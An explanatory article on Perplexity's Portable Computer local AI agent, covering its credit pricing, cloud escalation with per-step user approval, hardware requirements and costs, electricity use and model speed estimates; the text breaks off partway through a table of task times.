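# Perplexity's Portable Computer: credit-free local work and the cost of running AI agents on one's own machine

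## What Portable Computer is and what it needs to run

Portable Computer is an AI agent that runs on the user's own Nvidia hardware instead of in a data centre. Perplexity, the American company best known for its AI search engine, released it on 25 August 2026 as a local version of Computer, the cloud agent it had launched in February. Both carry out multi-step office work, such as reading a folder of documents and writing a report on them. Perplexity charges credits for cloud work, at 100 credits to the dollar according to its help page in September 2026. Nuñez (2026), in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, reported from the launch briefing that tasks Portable Computer finishes on the user's machine use no credits.

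The saving applies only to credits. The user still needs a paid Perplexity subscription and a computer with far more graphics memory than an ordinary laptop. The launch centred on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work that costs several thousand dollars.

Users need a subscription even if they never use the cloud, according to *Nvidia and Perplexity partner to bring AI to local hardware* by Quijano, who attended the briefing as an analyst for Jon Peddie Research. The cheapest plan, Pro, cost $20 a month at the time. The headline of Ubergizmo's *Perplexity Portable Computer Brings Offline AI With Zero Monthly Fees* (2026) is therefore wrong about the fees, though the article itself claims only that there are no monthly *token* fees, meaning charges for the amount of text a model processes. The headline's "offline" also needs a qualification, since the agent needs a connection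 to search the web and post to services such as Slack.

### Models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of a word. Cloud providers usually charge by the token for both what the model reads and what it writes. In a chat, the model reads the user's question together with the earlier conversation, then writes an answer. A short exchange may take a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

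An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as opening a file or running a search. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The loop repeats until the task is finished. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions, tools, memory and checks. HotHardware's August 2026 report on the launch lists three parts in any local set-up: the model, a harness, and a server, which is a program that loads the model onto the graphics processor and runs it.

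This loop is the reason why agents get through so many more tokens than chats do. A model has no memory of its own from one step to the next, so at every step the harness gives it the whole context again: the instructions, the files opened so far and the result of each earlier request. Suppose the instructions and the task take up 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. The model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 7,000 at the second and 43,000 at the twentieth. Over the twenty steps it reads 480,000 tokens, although the finished record of the task is only 45,000 tokens long. In general, with a starting context of *s* tokens, *a* tokens added per step and *n* steps, the total reading is

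*n* × *s* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. In the example, doubling the steps from twenty to forty nearly quadruples the total, to 1.76 million tokens. Servers reduce the effect by storing intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and cloud providers often charge less for these repeated tokens, but long tasks remain disproportionately expensive.

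The numbers in that example are invented, but TechSpot reports that Perplexity's agent, running a local model on a DGX Spark, used 520,000 tokens on the company's own test of 53 office tasks. It is unclear whether that figure is the total or the average per task. A total of 520,000 would mean fewer than 10,000 tokens per task, which is very little for research or financial analysis with tools, so an average per task seems more likely.

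A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the usable part may be smaller than the advertised one. The main model in Portable Computer has a window of about 260,000 tokens, but Perplexity found that it begins to struggle beyond 100,000. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* that the harness therefore summarises long contexts to bring them back under 100,000 tokens. Perplexity also kept the standing instructions short and the set of core tools small, Nuñez reports, and the harness loads further instructions only when a task needs them. The model rereads its context at each step, so a shorter context saves credits in the cloud and time and electricity on the user's own machine.

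### Computer, Personal Computer and Portable Computer

Perplexity sells three agents under confusingly similar names.

Computer is the cloud product. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, presented it in February 2026 as an agent for people who do not want to configure anything. In remarks reported in *Fortune* (Goldman, 2026), he contrasted it with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that had taken Perplexity's own engineers a long time to set up. Perplexity's help page, *What is Computer?*, describes an agent that works in an isolated space on the company's servers, divides large jobs among specialised sub-agents and can run on a schedule while the user is away. Computer requires no installation, works in a desktop browser and on phones, and uses credits for its tasks.

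Personal Computer came next, on 11 March 2026, according to Ground News' *Perplexity's Personal Computer* (2026). It is a Mac program that was at first open only to a waiting list of subscribers on the expensive Max plan. TechRadar's *'AI is the Computer'* quotes Perplexity as saying that the program runs on a dedicated Mac mini and connects to the user's local apps and Perplexity's servers. The Mac gives the agent access to local files and programs, but the large models run in the cloud, so the user still needs cloud computing.

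Portable Computer puts the model on the user's machine, along with the server, the harness, the tools, the connectors to other apps and the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can run code without reaching the rest of the system. People who run local agents usually have to find these parts separately and make them work together, but Perplexity combines them in one app. Nuñez reports that if the sandbox is unavailable, the harness switches itself off rather than running the tools unprotected.

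At the briefing, a Perplexity vice-president played a private investor with a folder of tax forms and investment documents. The agent went through the folder on a DGX Spark and flagged unnecessary fees, while the counter that normally shows credits spent stayed at zero. In a second demonstration, it analysed a start-up's user data locally, then sent the findings off the machine by posting them to a Slack channel.

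The same applies when the local model cannot complete a step. The app can ask the user for permission to send that one step to a larger model in the cloud, and then use the answer in the local task. This escalation uses credits. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* points out that users do not have to write rules for it, because the software identifies the step and the user approves or refuses. Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026), a post from early September, puts the number of available cloud models at more than fifteen.

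Some press coverage confuses Portable Computer, the local agent, with Personal Computer, the Mac program. Quijano uses the wrong name towards the end of an article about Portable Computer, and Deutscher makes the same mistake. An article on "Perplexity's Personal Computer" may therefore be about either product, and their costs are quite different.

### The local models

At launch, users could choose between two models, and Perplexity had promised a third.

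- **Qwen 3.8 27B** is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026; it has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training, and uses all of them for every token.
- **PPLX 27B** is Perplexity's own version of that model, with further training inside the Portable Computer harness.
- **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning**, from Nvidia, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, which makes it much faster and, in HotHardware's view of such designs, somewhat less capable for its size.

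Only Quijano lists an older and larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, as also available at launch. Tom's Guide adds that users will be able to use their own model and server. Nemotron was still "coming soon" in late August, and mid-September reports on the Windows version named only Qwen 3.8 27B as an example of a local model.

### Hardware, operating system and plan

The hardware required depends largely on the model. A graphics processor is fast only with data in its own memory, or VRAM. In the usual 16-bit format, 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB, more than any consumer card holds, so developers compress them, a process called quantisation. At four bits each, the parameters take up about 13.5 GB, and in practice somewhat more, because the common formats keep some parts at higher precision. The remaining VRAM must hold the working data for the context, which grows as the task goes on.

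This explains the minimum of 24 GB of VRAM, which Perplexity's vice-president described to Nuñez as a compromise between good performance and a wide choice of machines. HotHardware warns that a 24 GB card leaves little room for a long context. Depending on the server, the overflow either spills into the computer's slower main memory or stops the model from running. The DGX Spark that Perplexity used for its demonstration has 128 GB, shared between its processor and graphics unit, and Quijano saw about 80% of that, or roughly 100 GB, in use. A machine with the minimum can run the software but will have less room for long tasks.

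Portable Computer runs on the DGX Spark and other computers with the same GB10 chip, such as Dell's Pro Max with GB10, or on a PC with an Nvidia GeForce RTX (consumer) or RTX PRO (workstation) card that has at least 24 GB of memory. HotHardware names the GeForce RTX 3090 and 4090, with 24 GB each, and the 5090, with 32 GB. Quijano recognises only the 5090 among consumer cards, but that leaves out everything before Nvidia's current generation. The rule of thumb in Nuñez's report, "roughly a GeForce RTX 3090 or newer", could mislead a buyer into choosing an unsuitable card, because many newer cards have less memory than the 3090.

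Reports differ on whether RTX cards worked from the first day. Nuñez, HotHardware and Tom's Guide all include Linux PCs with RTX cards in the August launch. But Nvidia's 25 August post mentioned only the DGX Spark and described support for GeForce RTX and RTX PRO as coming soon. Android Authority and tbreak also describe the cards as later additions. The software may already have run on the cards while Nvidia was still tuning it for them, but neither Nvidia nor Perplexity has explained the difference. On 3 September, Nvidia listed RTX cards with at least 24 GB of memory as supported on Linux.

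The first release needed Linux, either Ubuntu or DGX OS, the system that comes with the DGX Spark. *Perplexity Portable Computer is now available on Windows* (Alexandrova, 2026) announced the Windows version late on 14 September in California (15 September UTC). The memory requirement stayed the same. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows, but only for RTX GPUs* lists two additions in the Windows version, scheduled recurring tasks and a standard way to connect the agent to desktop programs. Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026) also mentions connectors for Outlook, OneDrive and Word.

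At launch, Portable Computer works with any of Perplexity's four paid plans: Pro, Max, Enterprise Pro or Enterprise Max. Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card can try the local agent for the price of Pro, the cheapest of the four.

In mid-September, Nvidia expected support for the DGX Station, its much larger workstation, to arrive soon, though Quijano notes that Portable Computer needs far less power than that. Support is less certain for RTX Spark, a new family of Windows laptops and small desktops that is separate from the DGX Spark. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark PCs Packing 1 Petaflop Of Local AI*, reported that they would go on sale in October, and Nvidia has since announced their arrival. They have up to 128 GB of shared memory, and the larger versions should have enough for Portable Computer. However, HotHardware only presumed that it would run on them, and Quijano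 wrote only that Windows support would "open the door" to them, so it is worth checking Perplexity's current list of supported machines before buying one for this purpose. Perplexity had not announced a local version for Macs at the August launch, when it described itself as "very focused on Nvidia".

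## Which work uses credits and what it costs

Portable Computer can save a user at most the credits that Computer, Perplexity's cloud agent, would have charged for the same multi-step tasks. Ask, the company's ordinary search service, uses no credits, according to Perplexity's help page *How Credits Work on Perplexity*, so moving short questions from Ask to a local model saves none.

### The price of a task

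On 2 September 2026, 100 credits cost $1, and the help page listed four classes of Computer tasks. The last column below shows how many tasks of each class 10,000 credits, the Max plan's monthly allowance, would cover.

| Class | Credits per task | Price | Perplexity's example | Tasks per 10,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100–350 | $1–$3.50 | Summarise an earnings call and its risks | 28–100 |
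| Complex | 350–950 | $3.50–$9.50 | Compare competitors' prices and features | 10–28 |
| Heavy | 875–2,275 | $8.75–$22.75 | Make a pitch deck with market sizing and financials | 4–11 |
| Mega | 2,400–9,800 | $24–$98 | Build a dashboard and collect competitor data | 1–4 |

Perplexity gives these ranges as examples and doesn't guarantee them. It charges for the computing power a task uses and has no per-token rate that would let users calculate the price in advance. An agent rereads its context at every step, so a few more steps than expected can make a task cost much more. The "Usage" menu in a task's thread shows what the task cost and whether the credits went on text, images, video or audio. A month of those records is a better guide than the table for anyone thinking of buying a machine.

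The same help page gives a second, lower estimate for light tasks. The summary at the top lists about 15 to 70 credits (15 to 70 cents) per task, compared with 100 to 350 credits in the table. Perplexity does not explain the difference, though one of the estimates may be left over from an earlier version of the page. The discrepancy matters most to people who mainly run light tasks. A hundred of these a month would cost $15 to $70 at the lower estimate and $100 to $350 at the higher one.

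In May 2026 DataCamp, a company that teaches data skills online, had Computer compare eight coding tools. The run took about eight minutes and used 225.71 credits, or $2.26, and the result then needed about half an hour of editing. A Max allowance would cover about 44 such runs. The run used fewer credits than the closest example in Perplexity's table, a comparison of competitors, which is in the complex class and starts at 350 credits. But this was a single run, and Perplexity may have changed its task ranges since May.

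The editing probably cost more than the credits. If the editor's time is worth $40 an hour, half an hour of editing costs $20, nearly nine times the price of the run. A local model would have saved the $2.26, but that pays for less than three and a half minutes of editing. If the local draft had needed four more minutes of editing than the cloud draft, it would have cost more overall, even if the machine were free to buy and run.

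The wording of a request also affects its price. *Perplexity Hub*, a user guide (karozieminski, 2026), warns that an open-ended request to research a market can use more than 500 credits, while asking for five bullet points and three sources, and telling the agent to stop there, costs a fraction of that. The guide gives no measurements, but the advice is plausible because an agent with a clear stopping point takes fewer steps. Narrowing requests is free, so it makes sense for a user with high cloud bills to try it before pricing hardware. Otherwise, the estimated savings from the hardware will include credits that better requests would have saved anyway.

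Some of the most expensive work cannot move to Portable Computer's local models, which write only text and code. Perplexity lists video production among the mega tasks, for example. Someone who spends most of their credits on generated video would still spend them after buying a DGX Spark.

### Plans and allowances

Pro costs $20 a month and includes no monthly credits. Max costs $200 a month or $2,000 a year, according to Perplexity's Max help page. Companies can choose between Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max. The table lists each plan's monthly credits, their value at the September price, and the number of runs like DataCamp's they would cover.

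| Plan | Monthly credits | Value | Runs like DataCamp's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | None | – | 0 |
| Max | 10,000 | $100 | 44 |
| Enterprise Pro | 500 | $5 | 2 |
| Enterprise Max | 15,000 | $150 | 66 |

An Enterprise Pro allowance is too small for even one heavy task, and Perplexity describes it as suitable for occasional, light use. With limited exceptions for enterprise accounts, employees cannot transfer unused credits to colleagues.

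Max is an expensive way to buy credits. It costs $180 a month more than Pro and includes 10,000 credits, worth $100. A Pro subscriber who bought those credits separately would pay $120 a month in total, compared with $200 for Max, or about $167 if Max is billed annually. Max's other benefits include quicker access to new models and priority support, but someone who wants it only for Computer would do better with Pro, as long as extra credits cost the same on both plans. Perplexity warns that credit prices can vary by plan, region and promotion, so users may want to check the price in their own account.

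The allowance also determines how much local work can save. Unused monthly credits expire at the end of the billing cycle, so a task that would have fitted within the allowance saves nothing when it moves to the user's own machine. Let *C* be the credits that a month's work would use in the cloud, *L* the part of them that moves to the local agent, and *A* the plan's allowance. The saving in dollars is then

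[max(0, *C* − *A*) − max(0, *C* − *L* − *A*)] / 100

The first term is the number of credits the user would have to buy without local work, and the second is the number they would have to buy with it. A Max subscriber who needs 8,000 credits a month and moves half of that work to a DGX Spark saves nothing, because the allowance already covered it. One who needs 14,000 and moves 6,000 saves $40, because only 4,000 of the 14,000 had to be bought. Pro has no allowance, so every 100 credits of work moved to the machine saves $1.

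A Max subscriber could save more by also switching to Pro. A subscriber who needs 14,000 credits a month pays $240 on Max, of which $200 is for the plan and $40 is for additional credits. After moving 6,000 credits of work to the local machine and switching to Pro, that subscriber would pay $100, of which $20 is for the plan and $80 is for the remaining 8,000 credits. Only $60 of the $140 saving comes from the machine. The other $80 comes from the change of plan, which the subscriber could have made without buying anything.

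New subscribers may also get a one-time bonus of 4,000 credits on Pro or 35,000 on Max, which expires after 30 days. With the monthly allowance, a new Max subscriber could have 45,000 credits, worth $450, in the first month. The bonus does not recur, even after cancelling and subscribing again, so the first month's bill is a poor guide to later ones. The first month is still a good time to find out what one's own tasks cost, since the Pro bonus alone would pay for about 17 runs like DataCamp's.

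### Expiry, spending limits and refunds

Computer uses bonus credits first, then monthly credits, and purchased credits last. Purchased credits stay in the account until the subscriber has gone a year without using Computer. Perplexity does not specify whether local use counts, so someone who buys many credits and then moves nearly all their work to Portable Computer could lose them. The help page is also inconsistent about what happens to purchased credits when a subscription ends. According to one passage, they stay in the account for up to a year, but according to another, the subscriber loses them at once. Until Perplexity clarifies this, it is safer to use them up before cancelling.

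When a user's credits run out, running tasks pause until more credits are available, and the user cannot start new ones. In some cases a running task continues and leaves a negative balance, which the next purchase or monthly allowance covers. Users can avoid these interruptions by turning on auto-refill, which is off by default and buys more credits when the balance falls to 500 on Pro or 2,500 on Max. They choose how many credits to buy each time and set a monthly limit on refill spending.

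Max accounts also have a monthly limit on credit charges. The default is $200, and subscribers can raise it to as much as $5,000. With the default limit, a Max subscriber could pay up to $400 a month, including $200 for the plan.

Perplexity restores the credits if a task fails through a fault on its side, such as a crashed tool or a network failure. It does not refund a task that finishes with a poor result or costs more than the user expected. If the user stops a task partway, Perplexity keeps the credits already spent but charges no more. Local law may entitle buyers to a refund of unused credits within 14 days of purchase in the EU, the UK and Turkey, and within 7 days in Brazil and South Korea.

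Because users pay for bad results too, a usable result costs more than a single run. If each run costs *c* and has a probability *p* of producing a usable result, a user who repeats the task until it works will pay *c*/*p* on average. A $15 task that succeeds three times out of four therefore costs $20 per usable result. The formula assumes that a second attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, which is pessimistic if the user improves the request. A failed local run uses no credits, so the local agent can fail more often and still cost less in credits. Each failed run still takes up machine time and the time of the person who has to notice the mistake.

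### Where charging begins in a local task

Suppose a small firm asks Portable Computer to list the renewal dates and early-exit penalties in sixty supplier contracts. The local model plans the work, the harness opens the files, and code running in the sandbox puts the dates into a spreadsheet. The model may read several hundred thousand tokens, but none of this uses credits. At a briefing on a related Mac feature, Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's engineering for Macs and iPhones, said users already pay for the hardware and electricity, "so we're not charging you for that" (Nuñez, 2026, *Your files stay put*).

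In one contract, the penalty depends on several clauses that refer to each other, and the local model cannot work it out. If the user has enabled escalation, the task continues like this:

1. The agent picks out the step it cannot complete and prepares a request for help. This uses no credits.
2. A classifier, which is a small model trained to sort text into categories, checks the outgoing text for personal information. This is free too.
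3. The app asks the user to approve this one transfer. If the user refuses, the text stays on the machine and there is no charge.
4. If the user agrees, a cloud model reads the text and sends back a written answer. It has no access to the user's files or tools. This step uses credits.
5. The local model uses the answer to complete the entry and moves on to the next contract, again without charge.

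Tom's Guide confirms that only the part of a task sent to the cloud counts towards cloud usage. If the user approves sending a question about one contract to the cloud, the other fifty-nine are still free.

The cost of the question is harder to establish, because Perplexity lists prices for whole tasks but not for a single escalated step. The procedure limits the cost, since a cloud model without tools cannot start a long series of searches and file readings. In the twenty-step example from the previous section, the agent read 480,000 tokens in all, and a single question of 5,000 tokens is about 1% of that. The cloud model may cost more per token than the average for a Computer task, and its answer adds to the cost, but one escalation should still cost far less than running the task in the cloud.

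Many escalations could erase most of the saving. The cloud model cannot look anything up in the user's files, so each request has to contain all the text it needs. Twenty requests of 20,000 tokens would add up to 400,000 tokens, not far short of the whole cloud task in the example. In Perplexity's own coding test, the estimated cost per task was about a third lower with occasional cloud help than with a cloud model throughout. The person approving the requests can track the total with the app's credit counter.

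For Max subscribers, an escalation uses credits from the monthly allowance and adds nothing to the bill until the allowance runs out. Pro subscribers pay for each escalation after their sign-up bonus runs out.

The classifier in Perplexity's Mac software, called "Privacy Gate", looks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords, Nuñez reports. It might miss confidential business information that contains none of these, such as a sentence about next year's prices. The user therefore still needs to read the text before approving it, which takes time on a long task with many requests.

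### Web search and connectors

It is unclear whether the local agent's web searches and its connectors to services such as Gmail and GitHub use credits. Neither Perplexity's price list nor the launch coverage gives a price for either.

There are good reasons to expect searches and connectors to be free in local work. Perplexity charges nothing for Ask searches, and a connector uses little of Perplexity's computing power because it mostly passes data between the user's machine and another company's service. A Perplexity staff member's account of the Mac feature also suggests this, since he named only the cloud model's planning and delegation as using credits, but he was describing a different product. Perplexity's price list also groups Computer's work across the web, files and connectors together, so searches in the cloud are part of a task that uses credits.

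The launch demonstrations leave it unclear whether work with external tools uses credits. The credit counter stayed at zero during work on local files, but Nuñez does not mention it when describing the post to Slack. SiliconANGLE reports that the app asks permission before it sends data to external tools, and that those tools get no access to files on the device, but that request does not necessarily mean there is a charge.

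Whether web searches in a local task use credits matters for much of the work that Perplexity advertises. Of the four examples in its price list, only the summary of an earnings call could easily run on files the user already has. The other three need information about competitors or markets, most of which would have to come from the web. Until Perplexity publishes a price for these searches, the promise of credit-free work is most reliable for documents and data already on the machine. Subscribers can check by running a local task that makes a few searches, refusing any escalation, and looking at the credit counter afterwards.

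### How charging differs on Macs

Since the August launch, Perplexity has brought local models to Macs in two forms, which use credits differently. Hybrid Compute, the feature that Staff described, came out on 1 September. It begins in the cloud, where a large model divides the task into parts and gives those that involve private files to a smaller model on the Mac. The small model's work is free, and a sidebar shows the tokens used, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*. The large model's planning uses credits, however, so even a task done mostly on the Mac is not free. In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, the agent worked for about 40 minutes on a financial model and an investor presentation, but Nuñez does not report how many credits it used.

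On 20 October, by contrast, Perplexity added a mode that runs both the model and the agent on the Mac, which saves credits, and sends data to the cloud only with the user's approval (Voorhees, 2026, *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*). This is much closer to Portable Computer. The mode is open to Pro, Max and Enterprise subscribers, and Perplexity recommends a Mac with an Apple processor and at least 36 GB of memory.

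Web access may cost more on a Mac. Voorhees says the Mac version uses cloud models for some jobs, including browsing the web and using online apps, and cloud models normally use credits. This doesn't show how Perplexity charges for the same jobs on Nvidia hardware, but it is a reason not to assume they are free there.

Someone who already owns a suitable Mac can use the new mode as a trial without buying new hardware. A few weeks of ordinary work would show how many tasks finish without the cloud and how many credits the rest use. The results would not carry over exactly to a DGX Spark, because the Mac mode runs Qwen 3.6 or a Perplexity version of Qwen, while Portable Computer uses the newer Qwen 3.8. They would still be better evidence than a demonstration.

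### Who decides on a charge

Asking users before each transfer to the cloud is supposed to protect them from unwanted charges and disclosure. Tom's Guide argues that a local agent would be much less private if it silently sent difficult tasks to the cloud. Few people would object to leaving the decision to a single user at home, who owns the files and pays the bill.

In a company, the person who clicks "approve" may have no authority over the data or the budget. Two practitioners, Mahapatra and Greis, want administrators to be able to block escalation requests so that employees never see them. Perplexity replies that someone must first enable escalation and that each approval covers only one action.

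The reply answers part of the objection. An employee cannot send a whole folder to the cloud by approving one question, and a company that never enables escalation should see no requests for it. But if each employee can enable it on their own machine, the company has to rely on everyone following its policy. Only a setting that employees cannot change would give Mahapatra and Greis what they want.

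Perplexity has built central controls of this kind for the Mac. Nuñez reports that Hybrid Compute lets administrators set one policy on sensitive data for the whole organisation and inspect a full record of what leaves each device. The record would help a company find an improper transfer, but only after the data had left. A company considering Portable Computer should ask Perplexity whether the same policy applies there, and whether it can block escalation completely or only restrict what employees send.

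Limiting the credit balance is a cruder way to control spending. A Pro subscriber with no credits and auto-refill turned off should be unable to run up a charge, whatever they approve. This is harder on the enterprise plans, because every user gets new credits each month. The 500 credits on Enterprise Pro limit included spending to $5 per person, but a small part of that would pay for a question containing confidential text.

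Separate approvals also make unattended work less useful. Scheduled tasks in the Windows version can run overnight at no extra charge in credits, but if a task needs help from the cloud, nobody is there to approve the request. The agent must either wait or continue with the local model alone, so overnight scheduling suits tasks that the local model can finish by itself.

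## What work on the user's own machine costs

A long task on a DGX Spark uses about two cents' worth of electricity. The machine cost $6,995 in October 2026, so nearly all the cost of local work is the purchase price. The purchase cost per task depends on how many tasks the machine completes before its owner replaces it, and therefore on its speed and how much of the day it spends working.

### The price of the machine

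Nvidia launched the DGX Spark in October 2025 at $3,999. In February 2026 it raised the list price to $4,699 without changing the hardware, citing a worldwide memory shortage in its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*. Funk (2026) reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* that buyers could still find the machine for close to its launch price in September. By 2 October the 128 GB version cost $6,995, 75% more than at launch.

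On the same day, Nvidia announced a cheaper version of the DGX Spark with 64 GB of memory. It is otherwise identical, according to Kampman (2026) in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*. Only Nvidia's partners sell it, and Dell charges $4,999.

The smaller version, with 64 GB of memory, probably has enough for one person using Portable Computer. In test results posted as *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm*, a user called shahizat ran a compressed copy of the main model that takes up 23.4 GB. That would leave about 40 GB for the operating system and the context. Quijano saw roughly 100 GB in use at the launch demonstration, but some server programs reserve a fixed share of memory when they start, whether or not the work needs it. vLLM (2026), the project behind one such program, reports that a single user running a much larger model on a DGX Spark typically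 filled less than 5% of the memory reserved for context. The 64 GB version came out after Portable Computer, so buyers should check that Perplexity supports it.

In February, the cheapest of the other GB10 machines was Asus's Ascent GX10, which cost $3,266.53 with a smaller drive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*. It may no longer be the cheapest. By the autumn, Funk writes, partners' machines cost about $1,000 more than Nvidia's list price of $4,699. Later in October, Clark (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup* that Dell was selling a GB10 machine for $1,000 less than the DGX Spark. If Clark was comparing it with the $6,995 model, Dell's price was about $6,000.

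Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card doesn't need to buy hardware. For anyone else, each $1,000 spent on a card or a computer comes to 91 cents a day over three years. If the computer also does other work, only part of that cost is for the agent.

Memory prices may take years to fall. Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026) explains that the three large memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, have moved most of their production to the faster and more profitable memory used in data-centre AI chips. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts forecast a further 58% to 63% in the second, which would roughly triple the price in half a year. New factories will not produce in volume before late 2027, and the chairman of SK Group, the parent company of SK hynix, expects the shortage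 to last through 2030. He has an interest in high prices, but most forecasters also expect memory to remain more expensive than it was before the shortage, even after the worst is over.

### Electricity

Reviewers have measured different power draws, partly because they ran different workloads. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* reports about 160 watts at the wall with the graphics processor busy, and 35 watts when idle with no monitor attached. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review The GB10 Machine is so Freaking Cool* (2025) reports 60 to 90 watts for many language-model workloads, just under 200 watts at most, and 40 to 45 watts when idle. ServeTheHome's *ASUS Ascent GX10 Review A New NVIDIA GB10 Solution* reports 120 to 130 watts under load for the Asus machine.

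The table assumes a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A user who pays 40 cents can double the last column.

| Power draw over 24 hours | Energy | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 W (idle) | 0.96 kWh | $0.19 |
| 90 W (lighter language-model work) | 2.16 kWh | $0.43 |
| 160 W (busy graphics processor) | 3.84 kWh | $0.77 |
| 240 W (Nvidia's stated peak) | 5.76 kWh | $1.15 |

A machine that works for 2.4 hours a day at 160 watts and idles at 40 watts the rest of the time costs about 25 cents a day in electricity, or $91 a year. More than two-thirds of that pays for idling. Switching the machine off between tasks would save most of it, but then it could not run scheduled tasks overnight. A powerful desktop PC costs more to leave on because it typically idles at 75 to 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware.

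Owners who want to measure their own machine's power use need a plug-in meter. The usual monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, shows only the power that the graphics processor uses, according to Nvidia's *DGX Spark Power Clarification*.

### Why writing is slower than reading

A language model processes a prompt much faster than it generates text, because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. The graphics processor can fetch a group of parameters from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together, so prompt processing is limited by how quickly the processor can do the arithmetic.

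Writing has to proceed one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the processor must fetch all the parameters the model uses, and it does little arithmetic with each of them. It spends most of its time waiting for memory. The highest possible speed, without the shortcut described below, is roughly

writing speed = memory bandwidth / data fetched per token

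The DGX Spark's memory bandwidth, the amount of data its memory can deliver per second, is 273 GB per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. Qwen 3.8 27B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. For shahizat's 23.4 GB copy, the formula gives a limit of 273 / 23.4, or about 11.7 tokens per second. HotHardware puts the model's speed on the DGX Spark at about 12. An 8-bit copy is 30.9 GB, which lowers the limit to about 9.

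Nemotron 3.5 Lightning uses about a ninth as many parameters per token as Qwen, so the processor has much less to fetch. HotHardware gives about 60 tokens a second for a model of this kind, which is five times Qwen's speed. The speedup is less than ninefold because some of the work, such as fetching the stored data for the context, does not shrink with the number of parameters.

By the same formula, a graphics card can be faster than a DGX Spark despite having far less memory. The GeForce RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second, more than six times the Spark's, which gives a limit of about 77 tokens a second for the 23.4 GB copy. That copy would almost fill a 24 GB card before the model processed any text, so owners of an RTX 3090 or 4090 need a smaller copy.

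When Shahizat sent the dense model sixteen prompts of 8,000 tokens at once, nearly all the answers had begun within 55 seconds, which suggests a reading speed of about 2,300 tokens a second. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark* reports about 6,000 tokens a second for models that, like Nemotron, use a small part of their parameters for each token. Its longest prompt was 27,000 tokens, and it concludes that adding context was "nearly free".

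This is too optimistic for agents. In an article for developers, Nvidia says that agents commonly use contexts of 30,000 to 120,000 tokens. When it gave three models prompts of 128,000 tokens, they read only 2,400 to 3,100 tokens a second, because a model has to relate each token to all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. One of them, Qwen3.5 35B, took 73 seconds in total, 41 of them to read the prompt. Long contexts also slow down writing. Another model in the tests, Qwen3 Coder Next, wrote 38 tokens a second after a prompt of 32,000 tokens but only 29 after one of 128,000.

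### Multi-token prediction

Software can get past the limit of one token per fetch. In multi-token prediction, as Nvidia describes it, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. The processor fetches the main model's parameters once for the whole group, so each correct guess saves a fetch. Because the main model discards wrong guesses, the draft model affects the speed of the answer but not its quality.

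Guessing tokens ahead raised the speed of Google's Gemma 4 model from 30.3 to 54.9 tokens a second, an increase of 81%, in tests by the owner who measured reading speeds. Guessing two tokens ahead worked better than guessing four, because the main model accepted 84% of the guesses in the first position but only 27% of those in the fourth. An anonymous post, *llama.cpp merges native MTP speculative decoding* (2026), reports an increase from 13.1 to 28.3 tokens a second on a DGX Spark for Qwen 3.6 27B, the predecessor of Portable Computer's main model.

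Reported speeds for Qwen 3.8 27B itself vary widely. OpenZeka's *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark*, a tutorial from a hardware vendor, reports 47.9 tokens a second with a related method called DFlash2, but its prompts and answers were only 128 tokens long, and an agent's context can be hundreds of times longer. The title of a 29 October thread on Nvidia's developer forum gives 38 tokens a second with the same method. An owner who replied to shahizat got only 10 to 12 on real coding tasks, apparently with the slower 8-bit copy and with multi-token prediction already on.

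These tests all used other software, and Portable Computer may be faster or slower, depending on which server and settings Perplexity chose. A buyer could use 12 tokens a second as a cautious estimate and not count on speeds near 48. Testing one's own tasks on a borrowed machine would give a better estimate than either figure.

### How long a task takes

The time that the model needs for a task is roughly

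time = *U* / *R* + *W* / *S*

where *U* is the number of input tokens that the server has not already stored, *R* is the reading speed, *W* is the number of tokens the model writes and *S* is the writing speed. *W* includes any reasoning that the model writes for itself before it answers, which the user may never see.

Suppose a task requires 30,000 output tokens. The table gives the writing time at the speeds above.

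| Machine and model | Tokens per second | Time for 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, Qwen 3.8 27B, HotHardware's figure | 12 | 42 minutes |
| DGX Spark, Qwen 3.8 27B, forum thread | 38 | 13 minutes |
| DGX Spark, Qwen 3.8 27B, OpenZeka | 47.9 | 10 minutes |
| DGX Spark, Nemotron-type model, HotHardware's figure | 60 | 8 minutes |
| RTX 5090, Qwen 3.8 27B, Nvidia | 131 | 4 minutes |

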